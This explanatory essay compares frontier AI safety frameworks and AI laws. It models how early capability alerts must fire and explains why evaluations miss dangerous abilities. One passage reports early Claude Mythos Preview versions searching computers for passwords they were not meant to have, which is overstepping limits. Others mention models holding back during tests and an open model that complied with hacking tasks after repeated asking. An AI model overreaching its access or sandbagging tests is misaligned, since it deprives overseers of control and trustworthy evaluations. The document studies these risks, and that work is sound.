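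The research threshold also governs when Anthropic must delay. A model that crosses it is "highly capable", and the promise to delay development and deployment applies to such models in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
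- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It must then match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does.

Neither promise applies if some rivals are careful and others are not, or if a model crosses only a weapons threshold. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but version 2.2 had required a pause in training whenever security was inadequate, regardless of what competitors were doing.

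Anthropic has also revised the research threshold. One way to cross it is for AI progress to run at double the expected rate, plausibly because AI is automating research. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that a constant or slowing rate of progress would not count, even if it estimated that progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. Anthropic has a reason to look for acceleration, since it wants to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. As a result, the same contribution from AI may or may not cross the threshold, depending on whether other sources of progress are slowing down.

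Most of the accountability in version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy comes from Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. Each report must discuss whether models have crossed thresholds, how much risk remains after safeguards, and whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide on deployment or development plans. If the case for going ahead rests largely on the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, must also approve the report.

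Anthropic does not time its Risk Reports to model releases. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. Staff may therefore be using such a model before the public learns of the danger. Risk Reports cover safeguards and overall risk as well as capabilities, so they tell readers more than a test score would. But Anthropic no longer promises to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when the question is unresolved, and it says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will settle that question.

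### Google DeepMind's alert levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and sets an alert level below each. A model that reaches a critical capability level could pose a severe risk without further protection.

When a model reaches the alert level, Google DeepMind staff assess how near it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, which internal safety councils review. The alert does not oblige the company to install a particular filter immediately. If the model reaches a critical level for misuse, the company will make it generally available only after a governance body has accepted a safety case for the protections. For abilities that could accelerate AI research, the 2025 edition of the framework extends such reviews to large-scale internal use. It also recommends a security level for the model weights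 at each critical level, using RAND's scale.

Google DeepMind's current framework is firmer than the 2024 edition, which listed possible measures and let the company choose among them. A model that reaches a critical threshold should now not go past a certain point without an accepted argument for its safety, though Google DeepMind still decides what makes that argument adequate.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 defined thresholds by the catastrophic scenarios a model could enable. Meta would stop development if a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of these scenarios and Meta could not reduce the risk. If a model gave significant help but did not enable the scenario, Meta would withhold release until safeguards reduced the risk to a moderate level. OpenAI's framework similarly restricts release at its lower level and development at its higher one.

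### The requirements side by side

The table compares the dated editions described above.

| | Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Anthropic cannot show that a model is far enough below a threshold | Anthropic judges that a model has crossed one of four thresholds | OpenAI finds that a model has High or Critical capability | A model reaches an alert level, and later a critical level |
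| Safeguard that follows | ASL-3 deployment and security standards; standards for higher levels still to come | ASL-3 protections for weapons risks; monitoring, security projects and public reports for other risks | Security controls, and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | A response plan at the alert level; protections backed by a safety case at the critical level |
| Stage | Deployment standard before use; security standard before further training; equivalent interim measures allowed | No single deadline; delay for "highly capable" models in two competitive situations | High: security during development, other safeguards mostly before release. Critical: during development too | Before general release; also before large-scale internal use for AI research capabilities |
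| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, with board and Trust approval if the case rests largely on rivals' risks | Chief executive or a delegate, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice; the board can reverse | Internal governance bodies |
| Unclear evidence | Treat the threshold as crossed | Explain the judgement in a Risk Report | Weigh all the evidence or order deeper tests | Use the alert level to start further assessment |

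Only version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy directly required added safeguards in response to uncertainty. Google DeepMind's alert level also addresses uncertainty, but reaching it triggers an assessment and a plan, which may not lead to new protections immediately.

The "stage" row matters most for dangers that begin inside the company, before release. OpenAI's cybersecurity rules and Google DeepMind's rules for AI research cover these dangers only when internal use is large-scale. Neither set of rules gives outsiders a number of users or tasks at which the requirement begins.

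### Allowance for rivals' models

A threshold can also depend on what other companies have released. If a developer measures only how much its model adds to the tools people already have, that amount shrinks whenever a rival releases something similar, even though the developer's own model is just as capable.

OpenAI and Anthropic use baselines from a fixed year to keep a rival's release from changing the result. OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice with what the tools of 2021 could provide. Anthropic defines its threshold for novel weapons relative to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A rival's release could more easily change the result of Meta's test, which asked whether a model "uniquely" enabled a disaster.

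Competition can weaken safeguards even when the baseline is fixed. OpenAI may lower its requirements if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind says its adoption of its protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Anthropic's promises to delay now depend on competitors from the outset.

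A developer could defend these clauses on the grounds that withholding a model protects few people if an equally dangerous one is freely available. But the clauses also let other developers lower their standards after one careless release. OpenAI's conditions limit that effect better than a general appeal to competition would, because they require the company to admit the change publicly and keep its safeguards somewhat stronger than the rival's. The conditions still depend on the company's own assessment of the overall risk.

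### What the law adds

California and the European Union now require developers of the most advanced models to do some of what they had promised voluntarily in their frameworks, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. None of the three laws assigns a particular safeguard to each dangerous capability.

#### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how they handle catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage,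 from a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, including a model giving expert-level help with weapons or escaping its developer's control.

The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and applies mitigations based on its assessments. It must also describe how the company reviews those assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively internally. The company chooses the thresholds and mitigations. If it has promised to withhold a model until red-teamers fail to break its filters, it must do so, but if it has promised only to consider stronger filters, considering them may be enough.

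Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, so a company that breaks a published promise now risks a financial penalty as well as damage to its reputation. A developer may change its promise if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. SB 53 supplies some of the accountability that METR wanted in 2023, but it sets no minimum strength for the safeguards, so a company can reduce its risk of a violation by promising less.

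New York's RAISE Act came close to adding such a minimum. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company could not have met that requirement just by following a weak plan. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments with legislators. The amended law follows California's approach, requiring developers to publish a framework and follow it. After a safety incident, developers must report it within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, which helps the authorities respond sooner.

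#### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way to show compliance. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that refuse must still meet the Act's duties.

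Signatories to the code write their own frameworks, which define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities and set criteria for when a risk is acceptable. They may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they must take appropriate measures, which may include adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it. The code therefore requires signatories to act on unacceptable risks, but lets them set the criteria and choose the measures. California instead asks developers to describe their own consequences and keep to them.

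The code is more specific about security. It lists protections for a model's weights and allows a signatory to replace one only with an alternative that achieves the same objective. These duties depend mainly on the model's legal classification, and the amount of computing power is usually enough to classify it. The law can therefore require safeguards even if no capability evaluation has shown that the model can help make a weapon.

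Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models and can fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a provider to justify its assessment, so a company's conclusion that a risk is acceptable is not necessarily final.

#### Separate documents for legal compliance

Companies may meet these duties through documents other than their best-known safety policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices align with the California law and the EU code. OpenAI says that this framework applies legal thresholds of computing power, which its separate Preparedness Framework does not depend on, and that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also handles California's definitions in compliance frameworks separate from its Responsible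 Scaling Policy.

This arrangement lets a company keep voluntary goals that go beyond the law, but a promise in the voluntary policy may carry less legal weight than it appears to. An investigator checking whether OpenAI had broken California's rule on following a published framework would probably start with the Governance Framework, and might find no counterpart there to a promise in the Preparedness Framework to halt development.

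## How early must a trigger fire for the safeguard to be ready?

A safeguard takes time to build, so a company that waits for proof of danger before starting will finish too late. Two ways of starting early are Google DeepMind's alert levels and OpenAI's promise to begin work once a model seems likely to reach a threshold. How early a company needs to start depends on how fast models improve, how often it tests them and how long the work takes. A trigger is late when an evaluation correctly reveals a dangerous capability, or its approach, but a model can do harm before the safeguard is ready.

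### The timing condition

Suppose a company measures its models' hacking ability by the length of the tasks they can complete, in hours of a human expert's time. It considers a model dangerous once the model can complete 20-hour tasks. The company wants to choose an alert level, a shorter task length at which work on the safeguard must begin.

After a model passes the alert level, the company loses time in three ways:

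- It may have run its last test just before the model passed the level, so it may wait a full interval between tests, I.
- It then needs time E to run the next test and decide what the result means.
- It needs time S to build the safeguard.

In the worst case, the safeguard is ready I + E + S months after a model passes the alert level. For the safeguard to be ready in time, models must take at least that long to get from the alert level to the dangerous level.

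If ability doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^((I + E + S)/D) over the whole delay. Tests also tend to show less than a model can really do, for reasons the next section covers, so let true ability be g times measured ability. A model that scores exactly at the alert level A can truly handle tasks of length g × A. By the time the safeguard is ready, the company's best model can handle tasks longer by the growth factor. To keep this below the dangerous level H, the company needs:

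A ≤ H / (g × 2^((I + E + S)/D))

If I = 3 months, E = 1 month, S = 5 months and g = 1.5 (values invented for illustration), the total delay is nine months. If ability doubles every 8 months, it grows by a factor of about 2.18 in that time, so the alert level can be at most 20 / (1.5 × 2.18), or about 6.1 hours. If ability doubles every 4.7 months, the factor is 3.77 and the maximum alert level falls to about 3.5 hours.

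Saving a month on testing lets the company set its alert higher by the same amount as saving a month on building. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, that amount is about 16 per cent.

If the company overestimates the doubling time, its safeguard can arrive months late. Suppose it expects ability to double every 8 months and sets its alert at 6.1 hours, but the doubling time is actually 4.7 months. Models then go from the alert level to the dangerous level in about 5.3 months, and the safeguard could arrive 3.7 months late. Even if the company tested on the day a model reached the alert level, the safeguard would take six months and be about three weeks late.

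The company could avoid this by pausing the training of more capable models as soon as it has the test result, so that ability doesn't grow while engineers build the safeguard. The alert then has to allow only for the four months of waiting and testing, and can be set at about 7.4 hours even with the faster doubling time. Defenders of if-then commitments can fairly say that a promise to delay makes a late safeguard cost the company money instead of creating a danger. That is true only if the company really stops, and Anthropic now promises to delay in just two competitive situations. A pause at one company also doesn't slow its rivals.

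### Estimating the doubling time

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, made both estimates of the doubling time. It estimated 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). A company that had relied on the first estimate would have needed to lower its alert threshold by more than 40 per cent three months later.

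AISI records how long a human expert would need for each task in its collection of cyber exercises. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's successes and failures to work out the task length at which the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. The 4.7-month figure is the time this length had taken to double among leading models since late 2024.

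AISI based its estimate on few models, so it checked whether the result depended on any one of them. Leaving out any single model gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which in the example would put the alert between 2.9 and 3.8 hours. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's tests on software tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a doubling time for cyber tasks of 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019. The recent estimates are fairly close, even though they come from different sets of tasks. A company that relied on the longer average would set its alert too late, at 7.1 hours using Lyptus's figure since 2019 instead of 4.5 hours using its figure since 2024.

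The doubling time also depends on how much work testers let a model do. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's later *More compute, more capability* found that the trend for models of the past year was about 60 per cent steeper with a limit of 50 million. If the same proportion applied to the 4.7-month estimate, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months and the alert in the example would fall to 1.6 hours.

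The higher token limit raised the estimated task length for the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14, a sevenfold difference, while the example assumed only a 1.5-fold gap. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a company that tests with a low limit underestimates both how capable its models are and how fast they are improving. Because the gap is growing, the company should use the growth rate of true ability in the formula rather than the slower rate at which its own scores rise.

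### When progress comes in jumps

The timing condition assumes that ability grows smoothly. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both went well beyond AISI's trends. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Its tasks had also become too easy to measure how far ahead the two models were. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

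AISI also runs longer exercises called cyber ranges, in which a model attacks a simulated network. One, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps, according to The Decoder. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI then tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

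These results don't show that the models had passed the example's dangerous level, because finishing a 20-hour exercise three or six times in ten falls short of the 80 per cent standard. The networks were also small and undefended, and the models started with access to them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that GPT-5.5's launch led to no catastrophe. That is a reasonable argument against alarm about what either model would do in the world. It is less reassuring about timing, because it means that two companies got ahead of the trend at about the same time.

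A developer does not watch ability climb steadily past a line. It tests one model, then the next, and the second may be several times as capable. If a model can be J times as capable as the last one tested, the company should replace the growth expected between tests with J:

A ≤ H / (g × J × 2^((E + S)/D))

If capability grows smoothly and doubles every 4.7 months, it increases by a factor of about 1.6 over a three-month test interval. To allow for a fourfold jump instead, the company would have to lower the alert threshold from 3.5 hours to 1.4. If it kept the threshold at 3.5 and a model scored just below it, a successor 3.8 times as capable would pass both the alert threshold and the dangerous level by its first test, so the company would get no advance warning.

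Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that nobody can yet justify assuming there will be time to react. Developers plan to look for precursors, weaker abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous one. But a single underlying improvement might produce both at once, or a small increase in scale might take a model from a few precursors to all of them. A model might also become dangerous without ever showing the precursor testers chose. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and defend such assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the arguments. They say development should stop unless the assumptions behind a high-risk system hold with very high probability.

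This rule could halt much of frontier development if applied now, since Barnett and Thiergart themselves say the assumption of a sufficient gap "cannot be robustly justified". A developer might reply that a steady trend across many models is evidence of a gap, even if it isn't proof. The 2026 results only partly support that reply. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, got halfway through The Last Ones on average, so anyone following partial progress had some warning. Mythos Preview finished the exercise two months later. That would have left less than half the time the example allows for building a safeguard.

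### Tests that notice a crossing late

A company can test on schedule and still overlook a model that has passed the alert level. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, offer a mathematical model of how long such a mistake lasts. They place dangers on a scale of severity and give the tests a sensitivity r at each point. If the threshold is y* and the AI system's true level is y, the chance that the tests have missed the crossing is:

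chance of a miss = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y

The chance of missing the crossing falls as the system moves further past the threshold, provided that sensitive tests exist there. In one illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5 and AI systems rise by one level per period. The company detects the crossing after half a period on average if sensitivity is 2 throughout, but after 1.5 periods if it is 0.5. At the lower sensitivity, the chance of never detecting the crossing is just under 0.1.

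Bova and colleagues then suppose that there are few tests for the most severe dangers, so sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6. The company with the better tests still misses the crossing about one time in ten, but the other now misses it about four times in ten, because exp(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)) is about 0.41. If the threshold is above level 6, both companies miss the crossing more than 80 per cent of the time.

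These lags can be used to estimate g in the timing condition. If one level represents one doubling of ability, a lag of half a level corresponds to a g of about 1.4, and a lag of 1.5 levels to about 2.8. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the alert level would have to drop from about 3.8 hours to 1.9 for the weaker tests. This allows only for the average lag, and no alert level helps if the tests miss the crossing completely.

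Bova and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration, and they acknowledge that the sensitivity of real evaluations is hard to work out. Their model also leaves out false alarms. Their advice to divide the testing budget between abilities near the models' current level and abilities at the dangerous level still seems sound. Without tests for the dangerous level, a company's estimates will fall further and further behind, and without tests near the current level, it won't see its models approaching the danger. Bova and colleagues also expect competition to push companies into spending less on new tests as the rewards for speed increase. Older tests would keep the estimates accurate until AI systems became too capable for them.

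In AISI's exercises, an alert at 3.5 or 6.1 hours falls within the range the tasks cover, but a dangerous level of 20 hours is beyond the longest task. Setting the alert well below the dangerous level therefore gains time and means the decision comes while the tests can still measure capability.

### The buffers developers have used

Some companies schedule tests by the calendar and others by how much a model has grown. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that Anthropic was the only one of twelve developers to specify both a time interval (six months) and an increase in computing power (fourfold). The South Korean company Naver promised tests every three months, or whenever performance increased sixfold. Microsoft promised them at least every six months. Seven of the twelve scored 10 per cent or less on this criterion because they did not commit to a regular schedule.

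In the example, lengthening the interval from three months to six would lower the required alert threshold from 3.5 hours to 2.3. If tests are scheduled by calendar, a model can improve more between them when the company speeds up its training. Scheduling tests by computing power adjusts for this automatically, but would not account for gains from new tools, which can improve a model without further training. AISI lists events that call for testing, including a model beating the previous best on general benchmarks, a significant change to a system after release (such as a model update, web search or a longer context window), and outside discoveries that let users get more from it. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint had stronger results than the earlier one, which shows why a later version of the same model needs its own test.

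Frequent testing limits the delay before a company learns that a model is nearing a capability threshold, but the alert must still come far enough below the threshold to leave time to prepare the safeguard. Google DeepMind's alert levels provide some of this margin, and version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy also required a margin below each threshold.

In 2024, Anthropic reported that, in its first year under the policy, it had finished one set of evaluations three days late. In some tests, it had also left out standard techniques that might have raised scores slightly, such as having the model reason in steps or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It had used the three days to improve the tests, and its models were still far enough from the thresholds.

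The weaker testing could easily matter more than the missed deadline. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, ability grows by about 1.5 per cent in three days. If the omitted techniques would have raised measured ability by 20 per cent, a figure chosen only for comparison, leaving them out would be equivalent to testing more than five weeks late.

### Why securing the weights takes longest

The build time S differs greatly between safeguards. A company can add a filter to the service through which people use its model, but protecting the model's weights affects much more of the organisation. Anthropic's security measures, even for its lower ASL-2 level, covered suppliers, offices, staff, the separation of sensitive work, computing infrastructure and daily operations.

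Painter, METR's policy director, describes the difficulty in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025). Fewer than 30 people can be enough to build a frontier model, and someone told him that meeting the proposed security requirements might mean moving a start-up's entire team onto security. The higher levels on RAND's scale concern theft by states, and people disagree about whether a company could keep such attackers out at all, or for how long.

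Engineers also can't finish building a safeguard until someone has written the standard it must meet. OpenAI had not yet written its Critical standard in April 2025, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that Anthropic mostly described intended outcomes for its ASL-3 security measures. S should include the time needed to settle the missing details.

The table changes only the example's build time. The 2-month and 18-month build times are invented figures for a quick filter and a major security programme.

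| Time to build the safeguard | Total delay | Alert level if ability doubles every 8 months | Alert level if ability doubles every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 6 months | 7.9 hours | 5.5 hours |
| 5 months | 9 months | 6.1 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 18 months | 22 months | 2.0 hours | 0.5 hours |

A company could reasonably set a separate alert for each safeguard, since a single alert chosen for the filter would come far too late for the security programme. The alert for the security programme, though, may be so low that the test adds little to a schedule based on dates alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could already handle 16-minute tasks, so a half-hour alert would have gone off within about one more doubling of task length.

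Painter reports that commitments encourage companies to start security work early. Companies that do so shorten the part of S that remains when the alert goes off.

### Deadlines inside the company

Many commitments set the deadline at public release, which gives engineers more time if the danger comes from outside users. Suppose a company releases its models three months after finishing them. It can use those months to complete a filter against public misuse, so the delay the alert must cover falls from nine months to six, and the alert threshold can rise from 3.5 hours to 5.5.

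Safeguards against theft, or against a model causing damage on the company's own systems, don't have that extra time, because those dangers begin once the model exists or staff start using it. A company that plans all its safeguards around the release date could therefore be three months late with the internal ones. Some must be ready even before testing begins, because a model can do harm during a test. Barnett and Thiergart note that developers now accept that some AI systems may be unsafe even to create. For such systems, a useful warning has to come from an earlier, weaker model.

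Internal use can also bring the deadline forward by speeding up progress. Painter worries about AI systems that automate AI research, because they would make it hard to put any limit on how fast other abilities will improve. If a model that staff were already using halved the doubling time from 4.7 months to 2.35, the alert in the example would have to fall from 3.5 hours to just under one. A company that had based its alert on past trends would have set it too high, and might not discover this until after the model had passed the alert level.

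### Releases that nobody can recall

If a company hosts a model itself and discovers a dangerous ability late, it can still restrict access, add filters or withdraw the model. It can do none of this once it has published the weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) says that publishing the weights of a dangerous model creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". People can copy the model, remove its refusals and run it where nobody can monitor them. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, but complied after the testers simply asked again a few times.

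The last test before an open release therefore has to allow for everything that people may later learn to do with the model, so g must cover more than what testers missed this month. In its work on token limits, AISI found that one recent model went from 40-minute tasks to 4-hour tasks when given more tokens, with no change to its weights. If a model that scored 3.5 hours on a limited test made the same sixfold gain, it would reach 21 hours and pass the example's dangerous level. More people can also achieve such gains as the price of running models falls.

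Developers can try to build protection into the weights by removing dangerous material from the training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked well for open models of proteins, but that further training might undo it. Developers have to filter the data before training starts, so a test of the finished model comes too late to trigger this safeguard unless they are willing to retrain the model.

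Even so, a ban on open release isn't an obvious choice. AISI acknowledges that open models let people keep their data private, adapt a model to their needs and do safety research that requires the weights. They can also be much cheaper to run. A 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far.

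Open releases also limit how long everyone else has to prepare. AISI found that leading open models had the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. It treats this gap as time for people defending computer systems to use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A software maker that needed six months to find and fix the flaws in its software would finish a month early if the gap were seven months, but two months late if it were four. AISI does not claim that the gap will stay the same, or that open models will match the sudden gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the same schedule.

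## Why do evaluations miss thresholds that a model has crossed?

Missing a threshold is worse than detecting it late, because the company never learns that the model crossed it and so never starts work on safeguards. Testers may fail to bring out an ability, use a task too unlike the real one, or use a task too easy to show how capable the model is. The model may also hold back during the test or change afterward.

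### What a failed test can establish

Suppose a model fails a hacking exercise in all 100 attempts. If the attempts are independent, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its true success rate is below about 3 per cent. That limit holds only for this exercise, with the prompts, tools and time that the testers supplied. The failures do not show how the model would do with better tools, and running the same test another thousand times would not show this either.

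Barnett and Thiergart deny that evaluations can set an upper bound on ability, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have seen the best a model can do. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of a set of memory flaws in software on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Another team, Project Naptime, then gave the same model a new scaffold, the supporting software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. With the new scaffold, the model exploited 71 per cent of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts.

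A model may also narrowly fail every component of a dangerous task and then learn what it lacks from material in its prompt. Testing the components separately would make such a model look safe.

How much a missed ability matters depends on who might use it. For misuse by people, testers need to find only what attackers could find. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle but doubt that current evaluations achieve it. But a model acting on its own against its developer's wishes might use abilities that no human had managed to draw out.

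### Weak elicitation

Scaffolds still make a large difference. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives results for a task in which a model must make a low-level program run faster. With the standard scaffold, the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up, just under the 200-fold mark that Anthropic treats as equivalent to eight hours of human work. With an experimental scaffold, it reached 427-fold, which is well past the 300-fold mark for 40 hours and higher than the 399-fold that Mythos Preview achieved with the standard scaffold.

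Anthropic no longer bases threshold decisions on this group of tasks, so the gap didn't affect any decisions. But a company that had set an alert at 40 hours and used only the standard scaffold would have concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was far below that threshold.

Testing mistakes can also hide a model's ability. Anthropic found that a bug had limited some models to 200,000 tokens of working text when they could handle a million. In Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the grading had marked some correct solutions as wrong. Anthropic reran Claude Opus 4.6 on the tests affected by the bug and says its earlier conclusions stand. It also admits that, late in the process, it found oversights that could have led it to underestimate its models.

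Developers can try harder to draw out a model's abilities. For its biology tests, Anthropic uses a version of the model without trained refusals, gives it search and specialist tools, rewrites prompts after studying failures, and reports the highest score from several versions of the model. Such effort clearly helps. The better scaffold more than doubled the speed-up for Claude Opus 4.6, and Project Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate fourteenfold before counting repeated attempts. Neither result shows how much ability remained hidden after the improvement. Outside groups that tested Mythos Preview described their results as lower bounds, partly because the model's hacking performance was still rising when it reached their token limit.

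Which safeguard is missing depends on which ability the testers failed to bring out. Under OpenAI's framework, if testers missed a High level of ability in cybersecurity, the company would release the model without the required protections against malicious users. If they missed it in AI research, the company would lack the stronger security controls against theft.

### Tests that stand in poorly for the real task

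Tests of biological skills have to use a safer task in place of making a weapon. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons up to 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a difficult virus. Scientists had already published a method for recovering that virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

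The 12 participants who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for ten people using Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for ten people using Claude Opus 4.5 in an earlier trial. Anthropic would have called the result notable if the average had fallen below 1.8. Nobody produced a complete protocol, although the best attempt had only two critical failures. The groups were small, and participants in the earlier trial could spread their 16 hours over four days rather than three, which may be why they averaged fewer failures than those using the newer Claude Opus 4.6.

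The trial could overstate the real danger, because laboratory work is harder than writing and a perfect protocol would not prove that its author could carry it out. It could also understate the danger, because an attacker has more than 16 hours. The malicious novice in Karnofsky's example has six months, about 65 times as long at full-time hours, and could try a step, see it fail and ask the model what went wrong. A model might help greatly with that process and still leave four errors in a plan written over three days.

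Other proxy tests of the same model gave different results. On a multiple-choice virology test with images, Mythos Preview scored 0.574, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. It also passed Anthropic's mark for notable capability on both long virology tasks. When more than a dozen specialists rated how much the model could help an attacker, on a scale from 0 to 4, the median was 2 and nobody gave a 4. A company would probably have declared the threshold crossed if it had relied only on the question sets, but probably not if it had relied only on the protocol trial.

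Small choices in building a test can also lower a model's score. Anthropic gave models 50 groups of crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser, with some of its defences removed, and asked them to turn one into a working attack. Successful runs by Mythos Preview almost always used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, did better, so the first version of the test had understated what it could do. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 had recognised the two flaws as the most promising but failed to exploit them, and that it had more success when it explored the others instead.

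A test can miss a danger because its setting is too unlike real use. Anthropic gave its own staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour. In testing and internal use, early versions sometimes took reckless steps to finish a task, such as searching a computer for passwords they were not meant to have. Anthropic says it did not know how risky these versions were when it first deployed them. Its automated behaviour tests could not properly imitate the setting where the problem arose, which was long sessions on networked computers. The missing safeguards were tighter limits on what the model could access inside the company.

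In biology, the safeguard at stake is usually the filter that blocks dangerous answers. Anthropic did not depend on the protocol trial to decide whether to apply its filters to Mythos Preview. It found it hard to be confident whether the model had crossed the threshold for known weapons, and applied the filters anyway. An error about the higher threshold, for novel weapons, would have mattered more, because under its current policy Anthropic extends the protections to further uses only when a model crosses that threshold.

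The wording of that higher threshold also caused a problem, because better experiments cannot settle whether a model has crossed a threshold while the company is still deciding what the threshold means. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview and many other models already gave skilled weapons teams "significant help" in the literal sense, since they made such people more productive in general. It judged the model against a stricter reading, help comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably revise the text. It did so in version 3.3, in May.

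### Tests that have become too easy

Karnofsky observed that easy tests can reassure a developer only while models fail them. Once every strong model passes, the developer can't use these tests to tell a model slightly below the threshold from one far above it.

Anthropic tests AI research ability with a set of tasks, and for each task it set the best human performance as the mark. Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, exceeded the mark on every task. Anthropic says the set therefore no longer provides evidence that a model is below the threshold. Mythos Preview also solved all 35 of the Cybench challenges that Anthropic ran, succeeding on all ten attempts at each.

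Anthropic used less exact evidence to decide whether Mythos Preview had crossed the threshold for automating AI research. It combined scores from hundreds of benchmarks into one index and compared the recent rate of improvement with the earlier rate. Progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where Anthropic divided the two periods. The threshold concerned a doubling caused by AI, so the answer depended on what had caused the speed-up. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains to human research, but said it could not publish the details.

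Anthropic also surveyed 18 staff members. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months' work on its scaffolding. The final decision was based mainly on the Responsible Scaling Officer's judgement, from watching the model in daily use, that it was not close to replacing the company's researchers. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

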